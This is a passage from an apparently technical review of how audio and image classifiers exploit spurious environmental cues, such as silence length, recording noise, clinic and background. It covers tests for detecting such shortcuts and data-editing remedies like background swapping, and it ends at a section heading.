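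Matching removes this advantage by including equal numbers of positive and negative participants with each combination of characteristics. Suppose 80% of positive participants and 20% of negative participants have a cough. A perfect cough detector then has an AUC of 0.80. In a matched test set, coughs are equally common in both groups, so the same detector has an AUC of 0.5.

A cough can be a symptom of COVID-19, so it is not an environmental cue. The practical objection to relying on it is that people already know whether they have a cough. On a test set that the researchers built to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 20% of the uninfected, a short questionnaire about symptoms and demographics had an AUC of 0.757 and the sound classifier had 0.733. Combining the two raised the AUC slightly, to 0.787.

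Rooms may still have contributed. Ill people might record themselves in bed, for example, and matching on symptoms would remove some of that difference along with the coughs. To look for cues that matching had missed, the researchers replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person, so that none of the features came from an infected voice. A simpler classifier's AUC on the matched set fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. This suggests that part of the remaining performance came from unreported symptoms, recording environments or something else the study hadn't measured, though the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

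There are other reasons to suspect the recording conditions in COVID-19 data. *Recommendations for Successful Implementation of the Use of Vocal Biomarkers* warns that infected people have to isolate, which can give their recordings different background noise from those of healthy controls. The recording device can also matter a great deal. *Considerations and Challenges for Real-World Deployment of an Acoustic-Based COVID-19 Screening System* reports a classifier with an average AUC of 0.77. On one outside dataset, it scored 0.73 for breathing and 0.75 for coughs recorded on Android phones, but 0.48 for breathing and 0.42 for coughs recorded through a web browser. This failure doesn't prove that the classifier learned a shortcut, because the browser recordings may just have been unfamiliar, with people further from the microphone or the sound card processing the audio differently.

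### The silence before a fake voice

Banks and other organisations that identify people by voice need to reject synthetic speech. Researchers who build detectors for this have long relied on ASVspoof 2019, a dataset of genuine recordings and fakes from many speech generators. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues showed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the length of the silence at the start of a file was enough to identify many of the fakes.

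Developers of speech generators usually trim the silence from the training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder. The generators therefore produce speech that begins and ends abruptly, while a person in front of a microphone takes a moment to start.

The researchers trained a small network on only the length of each file's opening silence, in seconds. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained three larger networks on the sound itself, with and without the silence at both ends.

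| Network | Silence kept | Silence trimmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual convolutional network | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network with recurrent layers | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 8.3% | 27.3% |

With the silence removed, all three networks did worse than the small network whose only input was the length of the silence. The error rate of a recurrent network trained on untrimmed files rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the researchers trimmed only the test files. For RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 edition of the competition, the error rate rose from 3.6% to 15.5% after training on trimmed files. Adding the length of the silence as an input did not improve the networks' results, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

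The dataset's development files contain the same six kinds of fake as the training set, whereas the main test contains thirteen. With the silences trimmed, each network's average error on the development files stayed below 9%, and one network's was only 0.7%, so the networks could still recognise familiar generators from the speech alone. Their errors rose sharply on the main test, where the short silences had been useful because so many different generators shared them. A developer could easily have mistaken the benefit of this shared cue for an ability to detect new kinds of fake.

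Trimming the silence may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Silence in a real recording contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a generator may not imitate well, so the sound of the silence is legitimate evidence of a fake. Trimming removes that evidence along with the misleading length. Müller and colleagues accept this and object only to the uneven lengths, which could disappear once a generator adds pauses.

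### Compression, noise and blanked pauses

Real and fake recordings can differ in more than silence. If the real voices come from compressed web videos and the fakes come straight from a generator, compression will predict the label. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues deliberately created such correlations in ASVspoof 2019. They altered one class in the training data, then altered either the same class or the other one in the test data. In 2026, Sahidullah and colleagues extended the experiment to a network trained on randomly distorted recordings to make it more robust.

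The table gives equal error rates for the Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which both studies report, and for the more robust network, which only the 2026 study tested. On the unaltered dataset, the GMM had an equal error rate of 7.9%.

| What the researchers did to one class | GMM, same class in test | GMM, other class in test | Network, same class in test | Network, other class in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
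| MP3 compression | 0% | 98–100% | 0.5–0.9% | 36% |
| Blanking of non-speech | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% | 0.6–1.3% | 1.9–27% |
| Change of loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% | 1.3–2.2% | 7.8–9.9% |

The GMM made no errors when MP3 compression marked the same class in the training and test sets, but it misclassified almost every recording when compression marked the other class in the test set. The network trained on distorted recordings relied on compression much less, although an error of 36% would still make it useless in practice. Switching noise to the other class pushed even this network's error above 99%, so the training protected it less against noise than against compression.

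Blanking replaces some of the non-speech with digital zeros. Its effect on the network depended on which class the researchers had marked in training. The network's error was 27% when blanked pauses marked the fakes in training and then appeared in genuine recordings in testing, but 1.9% when they marked genuine recordings in training and then appeared in fakes. Loudness changes had little effect on the GMM, perhaps because the researchers chose the new loudness at random from a wide range, which made it a poor marker.

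Because planted cues only show what a detector can learn, Sahidullah and colleagues also analysed detectors trained on unaltered recordings. For each test file, they calculated how much more typical its share of non-speech was of genuine speech than of fake speech, and checked whether this predicted the detector's score. It did, more strongly than an estimate of the noise level did. Genuine files with a share more typical of genuine speech scored as more genuine, as expected from a shortcut. But by the paper's coefficients, fakes with such a share scored as less genuine, which a simple preference for longer pauses can't explain.

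The same paper found a recording effect in speaker verification, where a system decides whether two clips contain the same voice. On VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews and other online videos, the system's error was 0.39% when matching clips came from the same recording and 2.63% when they came from different ones. In both tests, the non-matching pairs shared a gender and a country. A shared recording raised the similarity score by about a third as much as a shared speaker did. Some of this may be due to the voice, which varies less within one conversation than across several years. But the shared room and microphone make the same-recording test a poor measure of how well the system recognises people.

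### The case for a real signal in the voice

Voice diagnosis researchers can accept all these faults and still argue that illness changes speech. Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used for speaking, and dementia affects memory and the ability to find words. A shortcut in one dataset doesn't show that these changes are too small to detect.

The results from the Mandarin recordings support this view. Accuracy was 81% on whole recordings and 57% on silence, and removing noise changed neither figure much. However, the silence test used only 65 recordings, compared with 290 for the whole-recording test, so the network had much less to learn from. The gap might have been narrower with equal amounts of data.

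NeuroVoz, a collection of Spanish speech recordings from 54 people with Parkinson's disease and 58 controls, is a better case because its creators report recording everyone in the same environment with the same equipment. *All I Hear is Noise* tested it with three sets of sound features and reported weighted F1 scores, for which guessing would give about 0.5.

| NeuroVoz recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
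| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| After noise removal | 0.68–0.74 | 0.48–0.62 |

After noise removal, the full recordings were about as informative as before, while the silences lost most of their value. This would be expected if the speech carried signs of the disease. But the original silences were almost as informative as the full recordings, which is surprising if the recording conditions were uniform. The conditions may have varied, or the "silence" may have contained breathing and quiet speech that the software failed to recognise. The test set also had only about 22 speakers, so a difference of 0.1 amounts to two or three people.

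Small and uneven test sets also weaken the evidence for shortcuts. In the same study, classifiers predicted depression from silence about as well as from full interviews, with scores of 0.66 to 0.74. But 76% of the participants weren't depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Both the silences and the interviews may have contained little information about depression. The result for dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, comes from a collection of 15 speakers, about three of whom were in the test set.

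Testing on a separate collection gives stronger evidence. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, trained a classifier on the original Pitt recordings and tested it on the Lu corpus, which uses the same picture task but has different speakers and recording conditions. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.745. If it had relied only on Pitt's background noise, it should have scored close to chance, unless the Lu recordings contain a similar link between noise and diagnosis. The Lu corpus has only 56 recordings, so the score is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way.

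Training on the noise-reduced version of Pitt made the classifier slightly better on Pitt's own test recordings but clearly worse on Lu. Applying the same noise removal to both collections helped, but scores stayed below 0.745. Sun and colleagues conclude that the processing itself harms generalisation. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that processing weakens the cue in Pitt's silences, because noise removal can eliminate a misleading hum and also damage useful details of the voice.

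Even a classifier that transfers well may not be using the sound of the voice, because a full recording also contains the words, and modern speech networks can pick up some of them. Sun and colleagues tested Kimi-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, without giving it any labelled examples from which it could learn the link between Pitt's noise and its labels. It scored 0.667 on the original Pitt recordings, possibly because it detected when a speaker described the picture poorly, which a transcript would also show. On the Lu corpus, its result didn't differ significantly from always choosing the more common class.

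Newer collections control the recording process. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) describes German speakers from several centres who completed the same eight tasks on an iPad under uniform clinical conditions. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, 2026) presents recordings of 200 healthy people, 150 with mild cognitive impairment and 50 with dementia, all collected through one digital platform. Pahar checked the stability of the recordings and reports clinically meaningful differences between the groups. These designs prevent the kind of split in file formats that affected the Chilean recordings. But the rooms can still differ, and in a collection from several clinics, the clinic can still predict the diagnosis if the proportion of patients to controls varies between clinics. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), a review, therefore recommends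 testing classifiers on other collections and in other languages.

The evidence for a usable signal is weaker for COVID-19. Han and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.71 for participants balanced by age and gender but not by symptoms; 84% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others. The UK study did match participants on symptoms. Its classifier had an AUC of 0.619 when tested on matched participants, and training it on matched participants too raised this only to 0.635.

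## How to test whether a classifier uses the context

A new random split of the same recordings can't expose a shortcut, so an audit needs other tests. Some check whether the label could be predicted from the context in the data. Others alter the context and measure how one trained model's predictions change.

### Training on the context alone

The simplest test is to remove the target from every recording and train a new classifier on what remains. If this classifier beats guessing on unseen recordings, the context contains information about the label. Gauder, Riera and colleagues released software that does this for speech with their paper *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (2026). It uses only the parts of each recording where nobody is talking.

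The group's earlier paper, *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets*, describes the steps. A detector estimates the probability of speech in every tenth of a second, and the researchers keep the parts below 0.5. They pass each part to wav2vec 2.0 separately, because its output for any moment can include information from the rest of its input, including any speech. They train a small classifier on seven-eighths of the recordings, score the remaining eighth, and rotate until every recording has a score. They calculate one AUC from these scores, repeat the procedure with 50 random divisions of the data, and compare the resulting AUCs with 0.5.

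In a small dataset, a useless classifier can easily score above 0.5. The 50 divisions show how much the result depends on the division, but not how much it would change with different speakers. For random scores, with n₁ patients and n₀ controls, the standard deviation of the AUC is:

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)]

The Chilean dataset in that paper had 17 people in each group, which gives a standard error of 0.10. Chance alone would put the AUC between about 0.30 and 0.70 in 95% of such datasets, and the observed 0.75 is just outside this range. The English dataset had about 155 people in total, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05, so its AUC of 0.66 is stronger evidence even though it is lower.

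The formula is only approximate for cross-validation, because the classifiers share most of their training data. A permutation test is safer. It shuffles the diagnoses among the speakers, repeats the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled data do as well as the real data. All clips from one speaker must receive the same shuffled diagnosis, because ten clips of one voice are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

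*All I Hear is Noise* shows how unstable small tests can be. One of its datasets has 37 speakers, with seven or eight in the test set. With one set of sound features, the score for detecting Parkinson's disease from silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise removal, while the score for full recordings fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Noise removal is unlikely to have added signs of Parkinson's to the silences, so the rise may be due to the small test set.

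The same study also tested the first second of each recording, which often comes before the participant speaks. In a dysarthria dataset, 85% of the first seconds contained no detected speech, so a high score on them is suspicious. In the NeuroVoz dataset, the first second did about as well as the full recording, but only 10% of the first seconds contained no detected speech, so the classifier may have used the voice.

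If a classifier trained only on the context scores above chance, the context predicts the label, but a model trained on full recordings may not use it. The link between context and label also isn't always spurious. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that it may reflect a real difference in how common a disease is between groups.

Even if a classifier scores near chance on the parts of a recording without speech, the speech may still carry cues from the recording environment. Some features can't be tested this way because they exist only in speech. Pitch is one example, and background noise can make software report half or double its true value.

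### Changing the context around the same target

A swap test keeps the target, changes the context and runs the trained model on both versions. It measures any drop in accuracy or change in the model's scores. Unlike the context-only test, it tests the model that the developer intends to use.

The edit itself can also lower accuracy, so the test needs a control like the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9. It also helps to use contexts from the training data. *SpurAudio* uses the same background sounds in its training, validation and test sets, so a drop in accuracy is less likely to result from the background being new.

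Some edits also damage the target. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, compared several kinds of edit on detectors of synthetic speech. Changing the non-speech parts leaves the speech generator's traces in the voice intact, so they treat a rise in errors as evidence of a shortcut. A rise in errors after removing a band of frequencies is ambiguous, because that band may contain real evidence that the speech is fake. Removing the lowest band harmed every detector.

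Changing the non-speech parts hurt the performance of detectors with ordinary training far more than that of detectors trained partly on recordings with trimmed silences. Telephone compression affected both about equally, as one would expect if it did harm only because it was unfamiliar.

But relative figures can exaggerate such differences. In one test, the ordinary network's error cost rose more than sixtyfold, but only from 0.004 to about 0.26. The error cost of the network trained with trimming rose by about half, from 0.20 to 0.30. The ordinary network had relied on the non-speech parts, but without them it still performed about as well as the other network.

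Using natural recordings avoids editing artefacts. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) chose real clips in which a target sound occurred with or without a second sound. For each of five pairs of sounds, they trained one network on target clips that all contained the second sound and another on target clips that never did. They then tested both networks on clips with and without the second sound. Each percentage in the table is the average of the accuracy on target clips and the accuracy on all other clips. The last column shows the first network's drop in accuracy minus the second network's.

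| Target and second sound | Trained with it: test with → without | Trained without it: test with → without | Difference between drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% → 86.8% | 80.1% → 89.9% | 17.3 points |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% → 71.3% | 84.5% → 76.2% | 9.3 points |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% → 76.7% | 81.3% → 80.7% | 12.4 points |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% → 57.9% | 82.9% → 82.9% | 26.8 points |
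| Dog, clock | 79.1% → 79.7% | 82.1% → 85.6% | 2.9 points |

The first network's accuracy dropped significantly for every pair except dogs and clocks, so Bolaños and colleagues conclude that four of the five pairs produced a shortcut. But the clips with and without the second sound are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The second network, which had never learned to link birds with wind, also did 8.3 points better on the windy bird clips. About half of the first network's drop for birds may therefore not come from a shortcut, and the remaining 9.3 points are within the margin of error. For applause, the same comparison makes the shortcut look larger.

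### Leaving out a site, room, device or date

Another test is to train the model on all sites but one, measure its performance at the site left out, and repeat this for each site. The same can be done with rooms, devices or recording dates. The result estimates how well the model would perform at a new site, and the drop from its performance at familiar sites shows how much a random split overstates this. The training sets for the two tests should be the same size, or the drop will partly reflect a shortage of data. AUC is usually a better measure than accuracy, because accuracy also changes with the proportion of ill people at each site.

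If performance drops at a new hospital, the cause is unclear, because the machines, staff, patients and stages of disease may all differ. A classifier that relies on the context may also perform just as well at the new site if the same misleading link between context and diagnosis exists there, as it did at the hospitals in the COVID-19 X-ray study. The test is impossible if all the patients come from one site and all the controls from another.

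Rane and colleagues ran a more specific test on a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. They suspected that factors such as the position of the scanner table might affect its estimates. For each of six such factors, they measured the network's error on scans where the factor had an unfamiliar distribution and on a matched control set. The average error differed by less than 0.07 years for each factor, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

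### Matching on a known confounder

A matched test set balances the labels at every value of a suspected confounder, such as age or clinic. In the UK COVID-19 study, matching removed most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. *Revealing Confounding Biases* (Goria, Polle and colleagues, 2024) lists reliance on a single overall score as one reason speech-based health studies, especially small ones, can overstate their performance.

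When there are too few recordings to match, a developer can calculate the AUC using only pairs of patients and controls from the same clinic. A score that depends only on the clinic then has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

Matching controls only for recorded factors. It can also hide a classifier's real ability to detect a disease if a matched factor is a consequence of that disease, as a cough may be. Each additional factor leaves fewer people who can be matched.

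Retraining on balanced data shows how much a model can learn without the confounder. Rane and colleagues trained a network to detect binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. When they retrained it on a subset of people in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that sex explained most of the original result, although the smaller amount of data may also have contributed to the drop.

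### Explanations as a source of suspects

All the tests above require someone to suspect a particular cue first. Explanation methods can suggest cues nobody had thought of, but these then need testing.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input affected the answer, often as a heat map. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), a study of synthetic-speech detection, non-speech received between 7% and 25% of the total attribution on average, depending on the speech generator. If pauses fill a quarter of a clip, even a map that spreads attribution evenly gives them 25%, so that share doesn't show that a quarter of the model's reasoning relied on them. Generators also imitate human pauses poorly, so part of this attribution may reflect legitimate evidence.

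Conclusions from heat maps may not transfer between datasets. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) found that non-speech mattered most for genuine recordings in both of its datasets, but its results for fake recordings conflicted.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a more direct method. The vision transformers in their study divide each image into 196 patches and can process it with some patches missing. The researchers therefore delete one patch at a time, which avoids painting it grey or black and confusing the network with an unnatural shape. The influence of patch k is the fall in the network's confidence in the true class:

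Δ_k = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k

The maximum score is the largest influence of any patch outside the box around the object, divided by the largest influence of any patch inside it. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box. The researchers tested three networks with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average score was 0.64 for a network trained with labels, and 0.68 and 0.35 for two networks that had first learned from unlabelled images, so the training method makes a considerable difference. Among the photographs with high scores, the researchers also found some in which the networks relied on watermarks.

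Some high scores have less to do with shortcuts. Ping-pong balls averaged between 3.2 and 4.8, but a ball may fill only one patch, leaving 195 others, any of which could have a larger influence. Boxes can also be wrong, as in one photograph of a rapeseed field where the box covered only a few plants and the rest of the crop counted as background. The method can miss a real shortcut, too. If a hundred patches show grass, deleting one may hardly change the network's confidence because 99 remain.

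### Auditing what a network has learned

Developers can also check whether a network's internal values contain information about a suspected cue, usually with a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the cue from the values in one layer. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. The probe can also succeed just because the cue and the target often appear together in the audit images. If most of the melanoma images have a dark rim from a microscope lens, a layer that represents melanoma also predicts the rim.

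Rane and colleagues designed ICON to avoid this error. It considers all the annotated cues together with the diagnosis, and divides the variation in a layer's values among them. First it finds combinations of cues that vary together with combinations of the layer's values. It then divides up the variation that each combination explains. Where two cues explain the same variation, the stronger one gets the credit. The shares, including one for variation that nothing on the list explains, add up to 1:

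share of cue 1 + … + share of cue q + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1

The most convincing test used a network that had never seen the microscope rim in training. The researchers audited it on sets of skin images in which the correlation between rim and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the rim a share of less than 1% in the last two layers at every correlation level, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12% and two other common methods also flagged it. In networks that had learned to rely heavily on the rim, ICON assigned it a large share.

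On simulated images with known answers, ICON's error for the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. For the output, an older statistical method had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

ICON can only assess annotated cues, and it may underestimate a cue that a layer encodes nonlinearly. It assigns shared variation to the stronger cue, which reduces false alarms but could hide a weaker shortcut that usually occurs with a stronger one. For the brain-age network, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained, and ICON can't show whether this came from a missing cue or from nonlinear encoding. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's findings with targeted tests.

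Bolaños and colleagues' method finds the cues a classifier uses without needing a list of them. It silences or masks short segments of a clip, measures how the classifier's output changes, and keeps only the most influential tenth of the audio. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts, and the method keeps those shared by at least three of the six models.

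For three of the four pairs that had produced a shortcut, the method identified the second sound, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the fourth, birds and wind, it produced only "Continuous Sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening to the clips. It did not report a clock for the dogs, where there was no evidence of a shortcut. It also reported an "Explosion" in ordinary applause and "Sneezing" from dogs, because the audio-language models had misidentified the sounds.

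### Editing one object

Counterfactual editing is a swap test for objects that are hard to cut out. Weng and colleagues removed a pacemaker from an X-ray with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. A second classifier, trained to recognise pacemakers, steered the model towards an image without one, and an automatically generated mask limited the changes to a small area. The test measures how much the diagnostic classifier's confidence changes between the original image and the edited one, so the test images don't need diagnoses.

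The direction of a change in confidence is better evidence than its size that a classifier uses the context, because the average size is never quite zero. For pacemakers it was 0.12 even in the network trained on balanced data, but those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving a net change of about 0.01 to 0.02. In the most biased network, removing a pacemaker lowered confidence by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26.

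The editor can learn the same spurious correlation as the classifier. If most pacemakers in its training images belong to people with enlarged hearts, the editor might shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier that steers the edits only on images of ill people, but they acknowledge that some edits still change more than the intended feature.

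### A worked audit of 60 voices

Suppose a developer has voice recordings of 30 people with a lung disease and 30 healthy people. Clinic A recorded 20 of the patients and 10 of the healthy speakers, and clinic B recorded the rest. Each clinic used its own microphone. The classifier's AUC is 0.76 when each speaker appears in only one part of each split.

The developer first measures how the labels relate to all the recorded metadata. *Check Your Audio Data* (Burkhardt et al., 2024) describes free software that does this for properties such as age and gender, including properties it predicts from the sound. Here the clinic alone predicts the label with an AUC of 0.67, and the patients are several years older. Clinic and age are therefore possible cues, but the model may use neither.

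A classifier trained only on non-speech scores 0.66, and 17 of 1,000 classifiers trained on shuffled labels score at least as high. The recordings probably contain information about the diagnosis even when nobody is talking. If the score had been 0.52, the developer could not have ruled out a cue in the speech.

Next, the developer divides the 900 possible patient-healthy pairs by clinic and calculates the original model's AUC for each group.

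| Patient recorded at | Healthy speaker recorded at | Pairs | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 400 | 0.90 |
| Same clinic as the healthy speaker | Same clinic as the patient | 400 | 0.70 |
| B | A | 100 | 0.41 |

The model gives higher scores to people from clinic A. Clinic A's healthy speakers score above clinic B's healthy speakers in 78% of comparisons, so sicker patients at clinic A can't be the whole explanation. The clinic, or something that differs between the clinics, therefore affects the scores. The result of 0.70 within clinics is about 2.5 standard deviations above guessing, so the model probably also uses something other than the difference between clinics.

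To test whether the model uses background noise, the developer takes noise from the pauses in clinic A's recordings and mixes it into clinic B's. The average predicted probability of disease rises from 0.41 to 0.58. Equally loud noise from other clinic B recordings raises it only to 0.43, so the model responds to something specific to clinic A's noise. If both noises had had the same effect, the model could still have been relying on the microphone or the room's echoes, because adding noise doesn't change either.

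Age could explain the remaining AUC of 0.70. Matching patients and healthy speakers by age and clinic leaves 14 of each, and the classifier's AUC on them is 0.66. With so few people, random guessing would often give an AUC anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72, so this result neither confirms nor rules out a real sign of disease.

Finally, the developer trains on one clinic and tests on the other. The AUC at clinic B is 0.60, while a model trained on 30 speakers from both clinics scores 0.66 there. With random guessing, the AUC at one clinic has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be chance. The developer can report that the model uses clinic A's background noise, but would need recordings from more people and at least one more clinic to find out whether it also detects the disease.

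## Removing environmental cues from the data

After finding an environmental cue, a developer can edit the existing recordings to hide it or collect new ones in which it no longer predicts the label. Only collecting new recordings removes the correlation between the environment and the label.

### Collecting without the tie

In a study of voices, researchers can break the link between diagnosis and recording conditions by recording patients and healthy speakers in the same rooms, with the same devices and over the same months. The recording order also matters, because microphones wear out and staff change. One simple method is to record people in blocks of four, with two patients and two healthy speakers in random order. The totals for the two groups then never differ by more than two, so if someone replaces the microphone halfway through the study, both groups will have used the old and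 new ones about equally. Staff should also log the room, device, settings and date of every recording. The log doesn't remove the link itself, but researchers need it to match patients and controls by clinic or microphone.

The people who collected the acoustic scene recordings described by Schmid and colleagues followed much of this advice. They recorded in several European cities with four devices running in parallel, so the device gives little information about the scene. They also logged the city and device, and the final test includes two cities that are not in the development data.

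Recording everyone with the same microphone also prevents a link between microphone and diagnosis, but the classifier then gets no training on other microphones. The Saarbrücken Voice Dataset contains healthy and disordered voices, all recorded with a headset microphone under controlled conditions. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) therefore simulates 20 smartphones by convolving these recordings with the phones' measured responses. Recording both groups equally on several devices would prevent the link and provide training data from different microphones.

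The main drawback of recording patients and healthy volunteers in the same places with the same equipment is inconvenience. Healthy volunteers have to travel to the clinic instead of using their own phones. If some patients are too ill to travel, staff have to take the equipment to their homes and to the homes of healthy volunteers too. The same budget therefore covers fewer recordings. This is often worthwhile, because adding more recordings doesn't weaken a systematic link between the recording environment and the diagnosis.

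Old clinical archives can't be fixed by recording more people. The participants in the Pitt dementia recordings of the 1980s have aged or died, and nobody can record the early stage of their illness again. Adding healthy speakers now would create a new link between microphone and diagnosis, since only healthy people would have used the new microphone. *All I Hear is Noise* covers UCLASS, a collection with 128 speakers who stutter and no healthy controls. Adding fluent speakers from elsewhere would make the source a perfect predictor of the label. A developer can sometimes keep only the recordings made under conditions that patients and controls share. In the Chilean dementia recordings, keeping equal numbers of patients and controls for each file format would leave 14 of the 39 people.

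### Cropping and cutting out

Cropping an image to a rectangle around the target is the simplest edit, but it keeps some of the background and doesn't change the lighting on the target. Segmentation follows the target's outline instead. It uses a mask, which is a grid with a 1 for each pixel of the target and a 0 for every other pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask turns everything except the target black.

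A classifier trained on images with the background removed also needs the background removed from the images it classifies in use. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 objects against a black background. It classified 84.2% of such images correctly but only 54.6% of ordinary photographs, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. An app that used such a classifier would have to separate the object from the background in every new picture, which takes time and adds errors.

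### Swapping backgrounds

Background swapping changes only the training images, so that the background stops predicting the label:

1. Make a mask of the target in each training image.
2. Cut out the target.
3. Fill the hole in the background, so that its outline doesn't reveal what was there.
4. Choose a background without regard to the label, paste the target onto it, and keep the target's label.

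Xiao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with random backgrounds and compared it with the network trained on unaltered images.

| Test images | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on random backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a same-class background | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Object on a random background | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a next-class background | 48.8% | 71.1% |
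| Background only, hole filled in | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Retraining raised the network's accuracy by 22.3 points on images with consistently misleading backgrounds and by about 18 points on images with random ones (the paper's text gives 17.3, but its table implies 17.9). The background hardly affected the retrained network. However, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 12.7 points.

Most of that loss seems to come from the pasting rather than from losing the information in the background. A third network trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, which are still informative. It scored 75.0% on unaltered photographs, only 1.8 points more than the network trained on random backgrounds. Rough edges, faulty masks and the lack of natural photographs in training probably account for much of the remaining loss.

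Better composites can raise accuracy instead of lowering it. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applied background swapping to all of ImageNet. A segmentation model finds each object from its class name, and another model fills the hole left by removing it. The method then pastes the object onto a background at a random position and size. A small vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 79.1% to 81.4%. With the usual training recipes, other networks gained between 0 and 4.5 percentage points.

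The small transformer's performance depended heavily on how the training data was prepared. When the researchers pasted objects onto whole photographs that still contained their own objects, it reached only about 32%. Varying the objects' size raised this to 43.0%, removing the original objects from the backgrounds raised it to 68.7%, and including unaltered photographs in training raised it to 81.2%. Preparing the masks and backgrounds took just under 30 hours on one multi-processor machine, about twice as long as training a medium-sized transformer, but other training runs can reuse them.

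Including unaltered photographs brings back some of the correlation between animal and background. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two animals, each usually photographed on a different type of ground. Shape indicates the correct animal 80% of the time, and the ground matches the animal in 95% of images. If a developer randomises the ground in 40% of the images, it matches in 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% of them. Shape is then the more reliable cue, so the best rule follows it whenever the two disagree. But this assumes that the network can't distinguish edited images from unaltered ones. If pasted objects have visible edges, it could learn to ignore the ground only in images with those edges. ForAug still reduced the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds for all the transformers tested, on both ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal.

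### A few hundred masks

General segmentation models may work poorly on unusual images, such as industrial or scientific ones. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, June 2026) introduced AutoBackSwap, which instead trains a small network to find the target. For the Waterbirds dataset, one person marked the bird in 287 images on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, which took a little over four hours. The network learned from these images to mark the bird in all the training images.

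One method separates each bird from its background using two masks. It cuts out the bird with a tight mask to avoid including any background, then erases the bird from the original image with a looser mask to avoid leaving traces of it. An image-repair model fills the resulting hole. The program then rotates, resizes and shifts the bird and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. This doesn't require labeling the backgrounds as land or water.

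The standard Waterbirds training set includes 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer also trained on a version without these exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with blended images and colour changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
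| Earlier background-editing method, given exact masks | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

AutoBackSwap performed almost as well when the training images included no exceptions to the usual pairing of class and background, because it creates its own exceptions by swapping backgrounds. Without exceptions in the training data, the reweighting and invariance methods in the comparison all did worse than ordinary training.

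Waterbirds is a favourable test, though, because its creators pasted birds onto backgrounds. The test images are therefore composites too, so training on pasted images doesn't put the method at a disadvantage. Roder and Schweighofer also chose their training settings on the version with exceptions, which a developer with a collection without exceptions couldn't do. Their other tests used computer-generated pictures. On vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the dog pictures of Spawrious, the gain ranged from zero in the easiest of six versions to 38 points in one of medium difficulty, from 34.5% to 72.5%.

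Masks that are too tight reduce accuracy far more than masks that are too loose. When the labels covered only squares completely filled by the bird, accuracy fell sharply, perhaps because parts of waterbirds stayed in the backgrounds that were then placed behind landbirds. Nauen and colleagues also found that shrinking the masks lowered accuracy, while enlarging them did not. The method used to fill the removed area matters less. Using the image's average colour instead of an inpainting model lowered AutoBackSwap's accuracy by only about 2 points.

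### Changing the light

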